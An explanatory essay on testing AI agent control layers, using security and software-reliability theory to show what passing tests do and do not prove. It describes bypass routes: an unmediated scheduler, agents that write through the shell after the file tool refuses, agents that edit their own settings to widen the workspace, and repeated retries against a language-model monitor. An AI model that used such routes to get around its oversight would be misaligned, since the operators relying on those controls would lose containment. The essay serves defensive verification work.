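# What passing test suites can and cannot show about AI control mechanisms

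## What is an AI control layer, and what does "no bypass path" claim?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a reasoning engine that selects and orders tool calls. A tool is any function the software offers the model, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Agents now work in software engineering and customer service, and some of their actions are irreversible. An AI control layer is the software around the model that permits, blocks, confines or records its actions. Developers often claim that an agent cannot bypass their control layer, and often support the claim by reporting that all their tests pass. Computer security specialists have argued since the early 1970s about how far passing tests can support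 such a claim.

The claim and the tests tend to appear on the same page. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes an open-source toolkit whose policy engine intercepts every agent action before execution, and later lists more than 9,500 tests among the project's merits. It also says that no security layer is a silver bullet. Microsoft does not argue there that the tests establish the interception, but readers could easily infer that they do.

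### From the model's output to an effect

A language model on its own only produces text, which can't change anything on a disk. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the runtime around the model that executes its tool calls the "harness". They argue that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent, including access to that person's files, accounts and network connections.

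Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes how a tool call works. A tool server sends the agent's client a list of tools with their descriptions and parameters. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the request, and the server executes it. The protocol has no built-in check on whether this agent may use this tool with these arguments. Developers have built several kinds of control to address this gap and others like it.

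A permission gate decides whether a tool call may run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or make the program ask first. Lecture slides from UT Austin show a typical set of rules that allows `git status`, asks before `git push` and denies any command that begins with `sudo`. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. According to Anthropic, the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in a prompt cannot loosen them.

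A tool gateway is a checkpoint between the agent and the services that carry out its calls. Microsoft's toolkit acts as one when placed between an MCP client and the tool servers. If the policy forbids `delete_file`, the gateway refuses the call before any server executes it.

A sandbox works at a lower level, limiting what a running process can reach. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code explains that the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start. If the agent runs a downloaded script that tries to open a forbidden file, the kernel blocks the attempt, even if nobody has read the script. According to Anthropic, permission modes decide whether a call runs, and isolation restricts what a command can access once it runs. Anthropic has spent more engineering effort on these boundaries than on any other part of containing its agents,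 and it reports that many of its most surprising security failures happened there too.

A monitor watches the agent and judges or records what it does. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks the ones it judges unsafe. Other monitors only write a log. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a design that filters a coding agent's requests to the operating system, reserves the word "mediating" for a check that intercepts and evaluates an operation before the kernel executes it, so that a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that reads the log afterwards can raise an alarm only once the operation has taken effect.

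### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Security engineers still measure such controls against a standard from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that studied how people with different security clearances could share one US Air Force computer. The panel assumed that one of those people might be hostile and able to write and run arbitrary programs. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a tool gateway built into the kernel of an experimental operating system and applies the same assumption to AI: "The attacker is the AI agent itself."

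Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. It must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Under the third requirement, Anderson accepts tests as evidence only for a mechanism so small that somebody can establish that the tests left nothing out.

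Anderson applied the requirements to a machine then in use, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

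In the report, Anderson is just as blunt about "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. Their results depend heavily on who is in the team. If a team fails to break in, he wrote, one can state only that "the security state of the system is unknown".

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the second requirement the name it still has, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They also told designers to be sceptical of programs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. They explained that gaps last because normal users do not try improper routes and so do not discover them. They called preventing all unauthorised use "a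 negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove a system meets because its designers must show that they anticipated every possible threat.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, bears on testing. A system can deny access unless a rule permits it, or allow access unless a rule forbids it. A mistake in the first design usually blocks legitimate access and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in the second allows access that should be blocked while the system still appears to work normally.

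### A gateway in eight lines

Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from writing files outside one folder, the workspace. The developer writes this gateway in Python:

```python
def gateway(tool, args):
    for path in write_targets(tool, args):
        full = resolve(path)
        if not inside(full, WORKSPACE):
            log("denied", tool, full)
            return DENY
    log("allowed", tool, args)
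    return ALLOW
```

The helper `write_targets` lists the files that a call would write. `resolve` turns each one into a full path, working out shortcuts such as `..` (the folder above), and `inside` checks whether that path is in the workspace. If any file is outside the workspace, the call is refused.

The agent can reach the disk in three ways. A file tool writes files, a shell tool runs commands, and a job scheduler stores a command and runs it later. The file tool and the shell tool call the gateway and stop if it returns `DENY`. The scheduler never calls the gateway, perhaps because a colleague added it after the gateway was in place.

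Each of the two tools has three tests: a write inside the workspace, a write outside it, and a write to a path that starts in the workspace and leaves it through `..`. The gateway handles all six correctly. The developer accurately reports that every test passes, but also reports that no path bypasses the gateway. The second claim is false, because an agent can schedule a command that copies a file into a system folder, and the file will be there a minute later.

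### A claim about all routes, inputs and states

Let *r* stand for a route to the disk, *x* for the input that the agent sends along it, and *s* for the state of the system at that moment, which might be freshly started, recovering from a crash or halfway through an update. Complete mediation of writes is then the claim that

> for all *r*, *x* and *s*: if a write takes effect, the gateway ran first and allowed it.

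People who say that an agent "cannot get out" usually mean something slightly different:

> for all *r*, *x* and *s*: no write outside the workspace takes effect.

The second statement follows from the first only if the gateway also decides correctly and the tool then writes the same file the gateway checked. Both statements begin with "for all", so one counterexample refutes either.

A test supplies one combination of *r*, *x* and *s*. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible file names of exactly twenty lower-case letters, so nobody tests every input. The tester picks one file path and assumes that the gateway will treat similar ones the same way. That assumption is often fair for inputs, because the same eight lines of code handle all of them. It doesn't extend to routes, because each route runs different code. How much six passing tests, or six thousand, should raise confidence is a statistical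 question, but passing tests through the file tool and the shell tool give no information about the scheduler.

Even counting the routes is hard. An earlier version of Governed MCP claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", a figure Son withdraws in the July 2026 revision. A rebuilt test program lists 59 routes from the agent to the system, of which 43 count as mediated. Ten of the remaining 16 only read descriptive data or touch no governed resource. The other six reach real resources, including messaging, without passing through a gate. Son offers the test suite and the list as support for complete mediation over the agent's tool calls and the functions open to its sandboxed code, but says that the argument covers the documented calls and is not a formal one for the entire stack. That seems about right, because the list can include only routes that somebody thought of.

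### Four ways for the claim to be false

The gate may run and make the wrong decision. In the example, `write_targets` has to work out which files a shell command will write. If the agent runs a script, the command line may not name any output file. The helper returns an empty list, so the loop never starts and the gateway returns `ALLOW`. The check ran, so this is not a bypass path, but the file is still written outside the workspace. Son measured failures of this kind. In a benchmark of 101 calls, 37 were dangerous, and the complete gateway let 7 of those through. One call that Son describes as a miss was a shell loop that looks like harmless renaming but hid every file in a web server's folder.

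Human approval gates have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that they approve out of habit, although it does not show how many of the approvals were mistakes. Even *Agenra* (2026), a policy language whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. Rules that apply to single calls can also miss a harmful combination. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of a policy that allows an agent to read a database and post to the chat service Slack, and so allows it to post the customer list to a public channel.

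A route may bypass the gate, as the scheduler does. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in products that people use every day. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in closed containers, and in one experiment they asked for a write outside the workspace. With approvals switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused, but its shell tool wrote to the same place. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs is a small number, and the researchers claim only that they saw no exception. No attacker was involved; the agent used another tool that could complete its task. Li and colleagues conclude that a check outside the model is "non-bypassable only for the path it covers".

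Claude Code's sandbox and its permission rules each leave a gap when used alone. According to the Vermont guide, the sandbox governs shell commands but not the built-in tool for reading files. Permission rules do govern that tool, but according to the UT Austin slides they do not constrain what a shell process does once it is running. *Kairos* (2026) proposes putting the monitor at the outer boundary of the agent's isolated environment, on the grounds that a monitor at the point where tools are called sees only the actions the agent declares. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) instead removes the gate from a map of routes and looks for any connection that remains, so its results are only as reliable as the map. Blocking one route at a time may achieve little. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that handle transactions, in which a control blocked 94%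 of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. That result has not yet been replicated.

Someone or something may alter the gate or switch it off. Suppose `WORKSPACE` is defined in a settings file inside the workspace. The agent can then use the file tool, with the gateway's permission, to redefine the workspace as the whole disk. With approvals off, all three agents that Li and colleagues tested wrote to their own settings files in every run. This showed that the files were writable, but not that the programs adopted the changes. Son makes a related objection to safety libraries that run inside the agent's process. The library has the same privileges as the agent, so the agent's process can undo the library's defences.

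Lastly, the running system may differ from the one the developer tested. According to Microsoft's list of limitations, if a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, while the dashboard still shows "governed". Every test of the toolkit could still pass, because the code is working as designed. Saltzer and Schroeder's default would have blocked every action, and someone would soon have reported the problem to the developer. Microsoft recommends a strict mode of that kind for production. Updates also make the running system differ from the tested one, though more slowly, which is why Li and colleagues tie each of their results to a product version.

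### The vocabulary of testing

A test runs software on a chosen input and checks the result, and a test suite is a collection of tests. The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the behaviour was right. In the six tests above, the oracle compares the gateway's answer with the expected `ALLOW` or `DENY` but does not check the disk. Li and colleagues used a stronger oracle. They inspected the container after each run instead of trusting the tool's output, and they counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

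A fault is a defect in code or configuration that can make the system behave wrongly. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) restates the usual conditions for exposing one: the program has to reach the fault, the fault has to corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption has to spread to an observed output. If any of these doesn't happen, the test passes. The results therefore look the same whether the system never fails or the suite never triggers a failure. In the example, the fault is a missing call in the scheduler, and no test reaches it.

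Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or conditions that a test suite executes. The six tests execute all eight of the gateway's lines, so its line coverage is 100%. That figure excludes the scheduler's code unless the developer measures the scheduler too.

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small, deliberate fault. Testers use mutants to find out which faults a test suite detects. If they remove the `not` from line 4, the gateway allows what it should deny, tests fail, and they call the mutant killed. If they instead delete line 5, which records the refusal in the log, all six tests still pass because none of them reads the log, and they say the mutant survives.

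Fuzzing means running a program on many machine-generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer run on the gateway could try a million strange paths overnight, but they would all reach it through the file tool or the shell tool.

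## What does a passing test run prove, and how much does it raise confidence?

A single failing test can refute the claim that nothing bypasses a control layer, but a passing test shows only that the layer worked in the case tested. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use testing to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

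Dijkstra's remark followed from a calculation. His university had a machine that multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 million billion, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

The remark has an exception, because a tester with enough time can try every input in a finite set. A modern computer cluster that checked a trillion products a second would finish Dijkstra's list in about five hours. If every product were right, the run would prove the multiplier correct, provided that its answer depends only on the two numbers. Checking every pair of 64-bit integers would take the same cluster about ten billion billion years.

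Some parts of a control layer are small enough to test exhaustively. Suppose a permission table covers 12 tools, 4 operating modes and 3 kinds of user, which makes 144 combinations. A developer who tests them all has proved that the table gives the right answer for each, but not that every tool checks the table.

### When a test set would amount to a proof

Testers who cannot try everything have to argue from the cases they tried to the rest. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra said that they can do so only by studying a program's internal structure, until they can conclude that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), worked out exactly what such an argument needs. They began with the idea of a criterion, a rule for deciding which sets of tests count as thorough. One possible criterion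 is that the tests must execute every statement in the program. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), restate the two properties that Goodenough and Gerhart required of a criterion:

- **Reliability:** if the program passes one test set that meets the criterion, it passes every test set that meets it.
- **Validity:** for every error in the program, some test set that meets the criterion reveals it.

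Suppose a program passes a test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion but still contains an error. Because the criterion is valid, the program must fail some other test set that meets it. But the program must also pass that set, since it passed the first one and the criterion is reliable. These can't both be true, so the program contains no error.

In practice, it is hard to show that a criterion is both reliable and valid. The developer's six gateway tests, for example, meet the criterion that a test set must try three paths with each of the file and shell tools: one inside the workspace, one outside it, and one that leaves it through `..`. If the gateway handles every such path correctly, the criterion is reliable, since every test set that meets it passes. But it isn't valid, because none of those test sets tests the scheduler, where the bypass is.

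Zhu and colleagues report two later results that rule out a general method. The first is that, for any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two properties, so having one does not distinguish a criterion from any other. The second is that no criterion that a computer could apply has both.

Hamlet and Taylor, in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), reached a similar impasse by examining the usual practice of dividing inputs into classes and testing one or two from each. One test can stand for a whole class only if the program handles all its members correctly or fails on all of them. Hamlet and Taylor prove that if all the members of each class shared the same required output and the same actual output, testers could show that the program was correct by showing that the two outputs matched in every class. That proof would not involve running any tests. If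 the classes are imperfect, one class can contain both inputs that the program handles correctly and inputs that it fails on, and the tester may happen to pick only inputs that it handles correctly.

### How likely was the suite to fail?

Most passing runs are evidence, not proof, and some are much better evidence than others. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) that data support a hypothesis only so far as it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws if it had any. She calls such a test severe. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she argues that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it.

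The same run can test one claim severely and another not at all. If the gateway allowed paths that used `..` to leave the workspace, two of the six tests would almost certainly have failed, so their success is good evidence against that fault. The run doesn't test any claim about the scheduler.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. Let *p* be the probability, before the run, that the control layer has a bypass path. Let *d* be the probability that at least one test fails if there is such a path. Assume for now that the suite always passes when there is none. Then

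> P(bypass, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If 200 of 1,000 control layers have a bypass path, *p* is 20%. The 800 sound layers all pass the test suite. If the suite catches half of the bypasses, 100 faulty layers also pass, and the chance that a passing layer has a bypass is 100 in 900, or about 11%. If the suite catches 95%, only 10 faulty layers pass, and the chance falls to 10 in 810, or about 1.2%. If the suite catches none, all 1,000 layers pass and the chance is still 20%.

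| Chance of a bypass before the run | After a pass, if the suite catches none | If it catches half | If it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 4.8% |

Extra tests raise confidence only if they raise *d*, because the formula does not include the number of tests. Suppose half of the probability of a bypass lies in routes that no test exercises. Then *d* cannot exceed 50%, and a developer who starts out thinking a bypass is 20% likely cannot get that figure below 11%, however many tests they add to the routes already covered. Adding one test on an untested route could lower it more than adding thousands on covered routes.

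Both *p* and *d* have to be estimated from evidence other than the passing run. Researchers estimate *d* by planting known faults and counting how many the suite catches. The starting probability *p* can come from evidence such as the developer's record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. An observer with no prior opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a team that has built three control layers, none with a known bypass, that gives 4/5, which leaves a 20% chance that the fourth has one. Even 20% is optimistic, because it assumes that the first three really had no bypass and that the fourth is the same sort of product.

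The way developers use a suite also affects *d*. If a test sometimes fails for no good reason, they may rerun it until it passes, which gives it several chances to miss a real but intermittent fault. Developers also repair the faults that tests expose and then run the same tests again. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers have corrected all the faults a set of tests was built to find, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. The final run before a release usually follows such repairs. It confirms them, but *d* is as low as before for faults the suite never caught.

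Mayo distinguishes a well-tested claim from a highly probable one, and she does not present severity as a Bayesian idea. A reader who distrusts the 20% can ignore it and ask only how likely the suite would be to fail if the claim were false. Both the Bayesian and the severity approach need that probability, and reporting only that all tests passed leaves it out.

### What *n* passes say about a failure rate

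Bayes' rule is used above to assess whether a bypass exists. Statisticians more often study how frequently a system fails, which they can quantify from the passes alone under strict conditions.

Suppose each trial has the same probability θ of ending in failure and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next. The probability that *n* trials all pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

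> (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so θ ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, because calculating that with Bayes' rule requires a starting probability.

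The shortcut is rough for small numbers of tests, so the exact formula is better there. If the gateway's six tests had been random samples of what agents do, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 39%. By the same reasoning, 9,500 passes would give a bound of about 0.03%. Few test suites support such a bound, because programmers write most tests by hand to cover particular cases instead of sampling them from actual use.

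If a test fails during the run and the developer fixes the fault, the cautious course is to discard the earlier passes and start counting again from zero. The repaired program is a new program, and the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure arise from it.

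### Failure rates too low to test for

The rule of three also shows how long a test must be. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. When failures occur at a steady rate per hour, the same rule applies to hours of testing without a failure.

Engineers have the most experience with very low failure rates in aviation, where critical systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this requirement is not absurd, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

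Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate should put the probability of surviving another *t* hours at *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). When *t* equals *t*₀, that is one half. So for this observer, a control layer that has run for 30 days without a failure has an even chance of running for another 30. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must first see a billion hours without a failure. A very confident prior opinion would shorten the wait, but then most of the final confidence would come from that opinion rather than the test.

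Testing many copies at once is one of several ways around the problem that help less than they seem to. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system with a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is more than a million years when testing a single copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

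Another approach is to find and remove faults until the failure rate is low enough. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them lowers the rate less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure by a factor of less than four. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

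A third way is to put two or more protections in series and multiply their failure rates. If a permission gate and a sandbox each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, only one in a million gets past both, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent versions would. One reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. A strangely encoded command might well defeat two filters from different vendors in the same way. A gate and a sandbox work on different principles, which should help, but the size of the benefit can't be assumed.

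The limits depend on the system and have changed over time. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can demonstrate a very low hourly failure rate if the system seldom receives an input and each test is quick. In their example, testing takes a tenth of a second per input. The expected test time is over a million years if the system receives ten inputs a second in use, but 16 days if it receives one a month. Ashmore, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. In a 2011 article that looks back at their paper 20 years on, Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. They say faster and cheaper computers allow far more testing than before, and the doubt then shifts to other things, such as whether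 the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy.

Their later point applies well to AI control layers. A gateway that makes a decision in a ten-thousandth of a second can process 3 billion calls in under four days. If no decision were wrong, that would be enough to claim, with 95% confidence, less than one wrong decision in a billion calls. But somebody has to know the right answer for each of the 3 billion calls. If the oracle that supplies those answers misses the same unusual commands as the gateway, the run will be clean and the bound will be false. The test calls must also resemble those the gateway will receive in use.

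### Random inputs and chosen inputs

A rule-of-three bound from 300 clean trials applies to later trials only if both sets come from the same mix of inputs. In security, this is the condition that most often isn't met. Littlewood and Strigini write that a program's failure rate depends on the environment it runs in, and they give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

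Tests designed to find faults do not reflect everyday use, and they shouldn't. Hamlet and Taylor explain that peculiar inputs make sense when looking for failures, but that only tests which mimic everyday use can give confidence in everyday performance. They also found that choosing inputs cleverly helped less than most testers suppose. In one set of simulations, they compared tests spread over carefully defined classes of inputs with the same number of random tests. The random tests were at least 80% as likely to find a failure in almost every setting. Choosing inputs clearly helped only when the testers had good reason to expect failures in particular places and concentrated their tests there.

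An attacker concentrates in this way. If the gateway has a fault that only one file name triggers, out of the 2 × 10²⁸ possible names of twenty lower-case letters, a billion random tests would have about a 1 in 20 billion billion chance of finding it. An attacker who has read the code can type that name and succeed on the first attempt. The same software would almost never fail for ordinary users but would fail every time for the attacker. Nobody can turn a bound on the failure rate for random inputs into a bound for chosen ones without knowing how the attacker chooses.

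The person or program choosing the inputs doesn't have to be hostile, either. An agent that is trying to finish a task will tend to drop methods that fail and keep looking for one that works, as the agent in Li and colleagues' experiment did when it turned to the shell. Its requests after a refusal are therefore not much like a random sample of its requests in general.

Even an attacker who guesses blindly benefits from being able to try again. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the control, independently of the others. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

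> 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 693 attempts and reaches 95% after about 3,000. An agent that makes 100 such attempts an hour would reach 1,000 in ten hours. The table below combines this formula with the rule of three. For each number of clean trials, it shows the highest failure rate the trials don't rule out and what could happen over the next 1,000 attempts at that rate.

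| Clean trials | Highest failure rate left open (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

Being confident that 1,000 attempts will all fail therefore requires many times more than 1,000 clean tests. The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the clean run can't establish that.

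The risk also depends on whether anyone reacts to the refusals. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and an operator stops the agent after ten blocked attempts, the chance that any attempt succeeds is only about 1%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which probably understates the risk, because a real attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt.

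### Checks made by a language model

Ordinary code gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input in the same state, so the developer would learn nothing by rerunning the gateway's six tests on the same version. But some controls, such as Claude Code's auto mode, use a language model to judge whether an action is safe. A language model usually chooses each word, or piece of a word, at random, with probabilities it computes from the input, so it may block an action on one run and allow the same action on the next.

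A single pass is weak evidence about a check of this kind. If the model misses a dangerous command 10% of the time, a test that tries the command once will pass nine times out of ten. The tester needs 29 clean runs of that command to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At a 10% miss rate, an agent that can repeat its request has a better than even chance of getting the command through within seven tries. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

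Repeated runs of one command reveal little about other commands. Suppose a tester collects 30 dangerous commands, runs each ten times and sees no misses. If the 300 runs are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate. But if the model's mistakes depend almost entirely on the command, so that it reliably catches some and reliably misses others, the repeats add almost nothing. The tester then really has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. The right bound usually lies somewhere between the two, and the tester can narrow it down only by using many different commands as well as many runs of each.

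Developers can remove most of the randomness by setting a model to always choose its most probable output. Repeating the same test then adds little, but the model may still change its answer when someone rewords the command, so the tests have to vary the wording instead. Asking the model three times and blocking the action if any answer is "unsafe" has a similar weakness. If the errors were independent, this would reduce a 10% miss rate to 0.1%. But if the model consistently misunderstands a command, all three answers will probably be wrong together, as the programs' answers were in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

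## How does mutation analysis measure the strength of a test suite?

Developers can't measure *d*, the probability that the suite would catch a bypass, on the actual bypass paths because they don't know what those are. Mutation analysis substitutes mutants, which are copies of the code with one planted fault each, and counts how many the suite kills.

### The procedure

The tester first checks that the suite passes on the original program, since otherwise a later failure might have nothing to do with the planted fault. The tester then chooses mutation operators, which are rules for making small changes to code. One common operator swaps comparisons, for example changing `if(x==y)` to `if(x!=y)` (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*). Others delete a statement, change a constant or replace "and" with "or". A tool applies each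 operator wherever it fits, one place at a time, and each change produces a separate version of the program, called a mutant. The tester runs the suite on each mutant and records whether any test fails.

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original on every possible input. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so the tester sets them aside before computing the score:

> mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

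No algorithm can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent, so people have to judge the hard cases. Shu and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are equivalent. Because equivalent mutants are excluded from the score, a suite that kills 60 of 100 mutants scores 63% if 4 are equivalent and 98% if 39 are.

Leaving equivalent mutants in the count makes a suite look weaker than it is. For a control layer, the opposite mistake is worse, because wrongly dismissing a surviving mutant as equivalent raises the score and hides a gap in the tests. Shu and colleagues tested how well 13 language models identify equivalent mutants, using 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs. The models did better overall than ten older methods but still made errors, so a surviving mutant in security-critical code deserves human review before anyone discards it.

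### Mutants of the gateway

Suppose that the developer wrote the gateway's helper `inside` as follows, and that the tools call the gateway through a wrapper that refuses the call if anything crashes:

```python
def inside(full, folder):
    return full == folder or full.startswith(folder + "/")

def checked(tool, args):
    try:
        return gateway(tool, args)
    except Exception:
        return DENY
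```

The workspace is `/work`. For each of the two tools, the suite tries `/work/notes.txt`, `/etc/hosts` and `/work/../etc/hosts`, one file per test. Nine mutants give these results:

| Mutant | Tests that fail, out of 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the path check (lines 4 to 6 of the gateway) | 4 | killed |
| Remove `not` from the path check | 6 | killed |
| Skip `resolve` and check the path as written | 2 | killed |
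| Flip `==` to `!=` in `inside` | 4 | killed |
| Drop the `"/"` in `inside` | 0 | survives |
| Check only the first file in a call | 0 | survives |
| Return `ALLOW` after a crash | 0 | survives |
| Delete the line that logs a refusal | 0 | survives |
| Replace `or` in `inside` with "one or the other but not both" | 0 | equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent because a path cannot both equal `/work` and begin with `/work/`. The suite kills four of the remaining eight mutants, so its score is 50%.

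The survivors are more useful to the developer than the score. Without the `"/"`, the gateway would treat `/work-backup/keys` as part of the workspace, because the path also begins with `/work`. If the gateway checked only the first file, an agent could name a harmless file first and a system file second. The original code has neither fault, but the suite would still pass if someone introduced either one. Four more tests would kill the four survivors: a write to a neighbouring folder, a call with two files, a forced crash and a check of the log.

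The suite would then score 100%, and an agent could still escape through the scheduler. Every mutant in the table changes code that runs only after something has called the gateway. The scheduler never calls the gateway, so a scheduled command does the same thing on the original and on all nine mutants. Mutation operators alter existing code, and the fault in the scheduler is a missing check.

Mutating the tools as well as the gateway helps a little. Suppose a mutant deletes the statement that stops the file tool when the gateway's answer is `DENY`. The gateway still returns the right answer, so all six tests pass even though the file tool overwrites `/etc/hosts`. This surviving mutant would show the developer that the tests need to check the disk as well as the answer. But the real fault is that the scheduler has no such statement, so a mutant can't reproduce the fault by deleting one.

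### Reach, corrupt and show

In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues sort surviving mutants by which of the three conditions for exposing a fault was missing. Either no test runs the changed code, tests run it but the program's state stays the same, or the state changes but no test detects it.

The gateway's survivors include all three kinds, and each calls for a different repair:

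- No test makes the gateway crash, so none reaches the mutant that returns `ALLOW` after a crash. The developer needs a test that runs that line.
- Every test runs the line with the missing `"/"`, but for these particular paths the result is the same with or without it. The developer needs different inputs to the same code.
- Deleting the log line does change what the program records, but no test reads the log. The developer needs a stronger oracle.

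For this reason, *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening the tests in a coding benchmark, treats the first condition separately from the other two. It first generates tests that reach the relevant code, then uses mutants to find wrong behaviour that those tests execute but do not detect.

A test's probability of catching a fault is the product of three probabilities. Suppose a random test reaches a faulty line half the time, the fault then corrupts the state one time in ten, and the oracle detects half of the corruptions. A single test catches the fault with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%, and 100 independent tests catch it with probability 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. But if the oracle never checks where the corruption appears, the third probability is zero, and no number of tests will catch the fault.

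A test suite with a weak oracle can also get a high score. Most tools count a mutant as killed if it crashes the test, even when the test checks nothing. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) repeats Schuler and Zeller's warning that programs without oracles can reach high mutation scores in this way. A developer who reports a score should therefore say how many kills came from explicit checks.

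### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

A mutation score is evidence of how well a test suite catches real faults only if two assumptions hold. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write correct or nearly correct code, which would make most real faults small departures from correct code. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.

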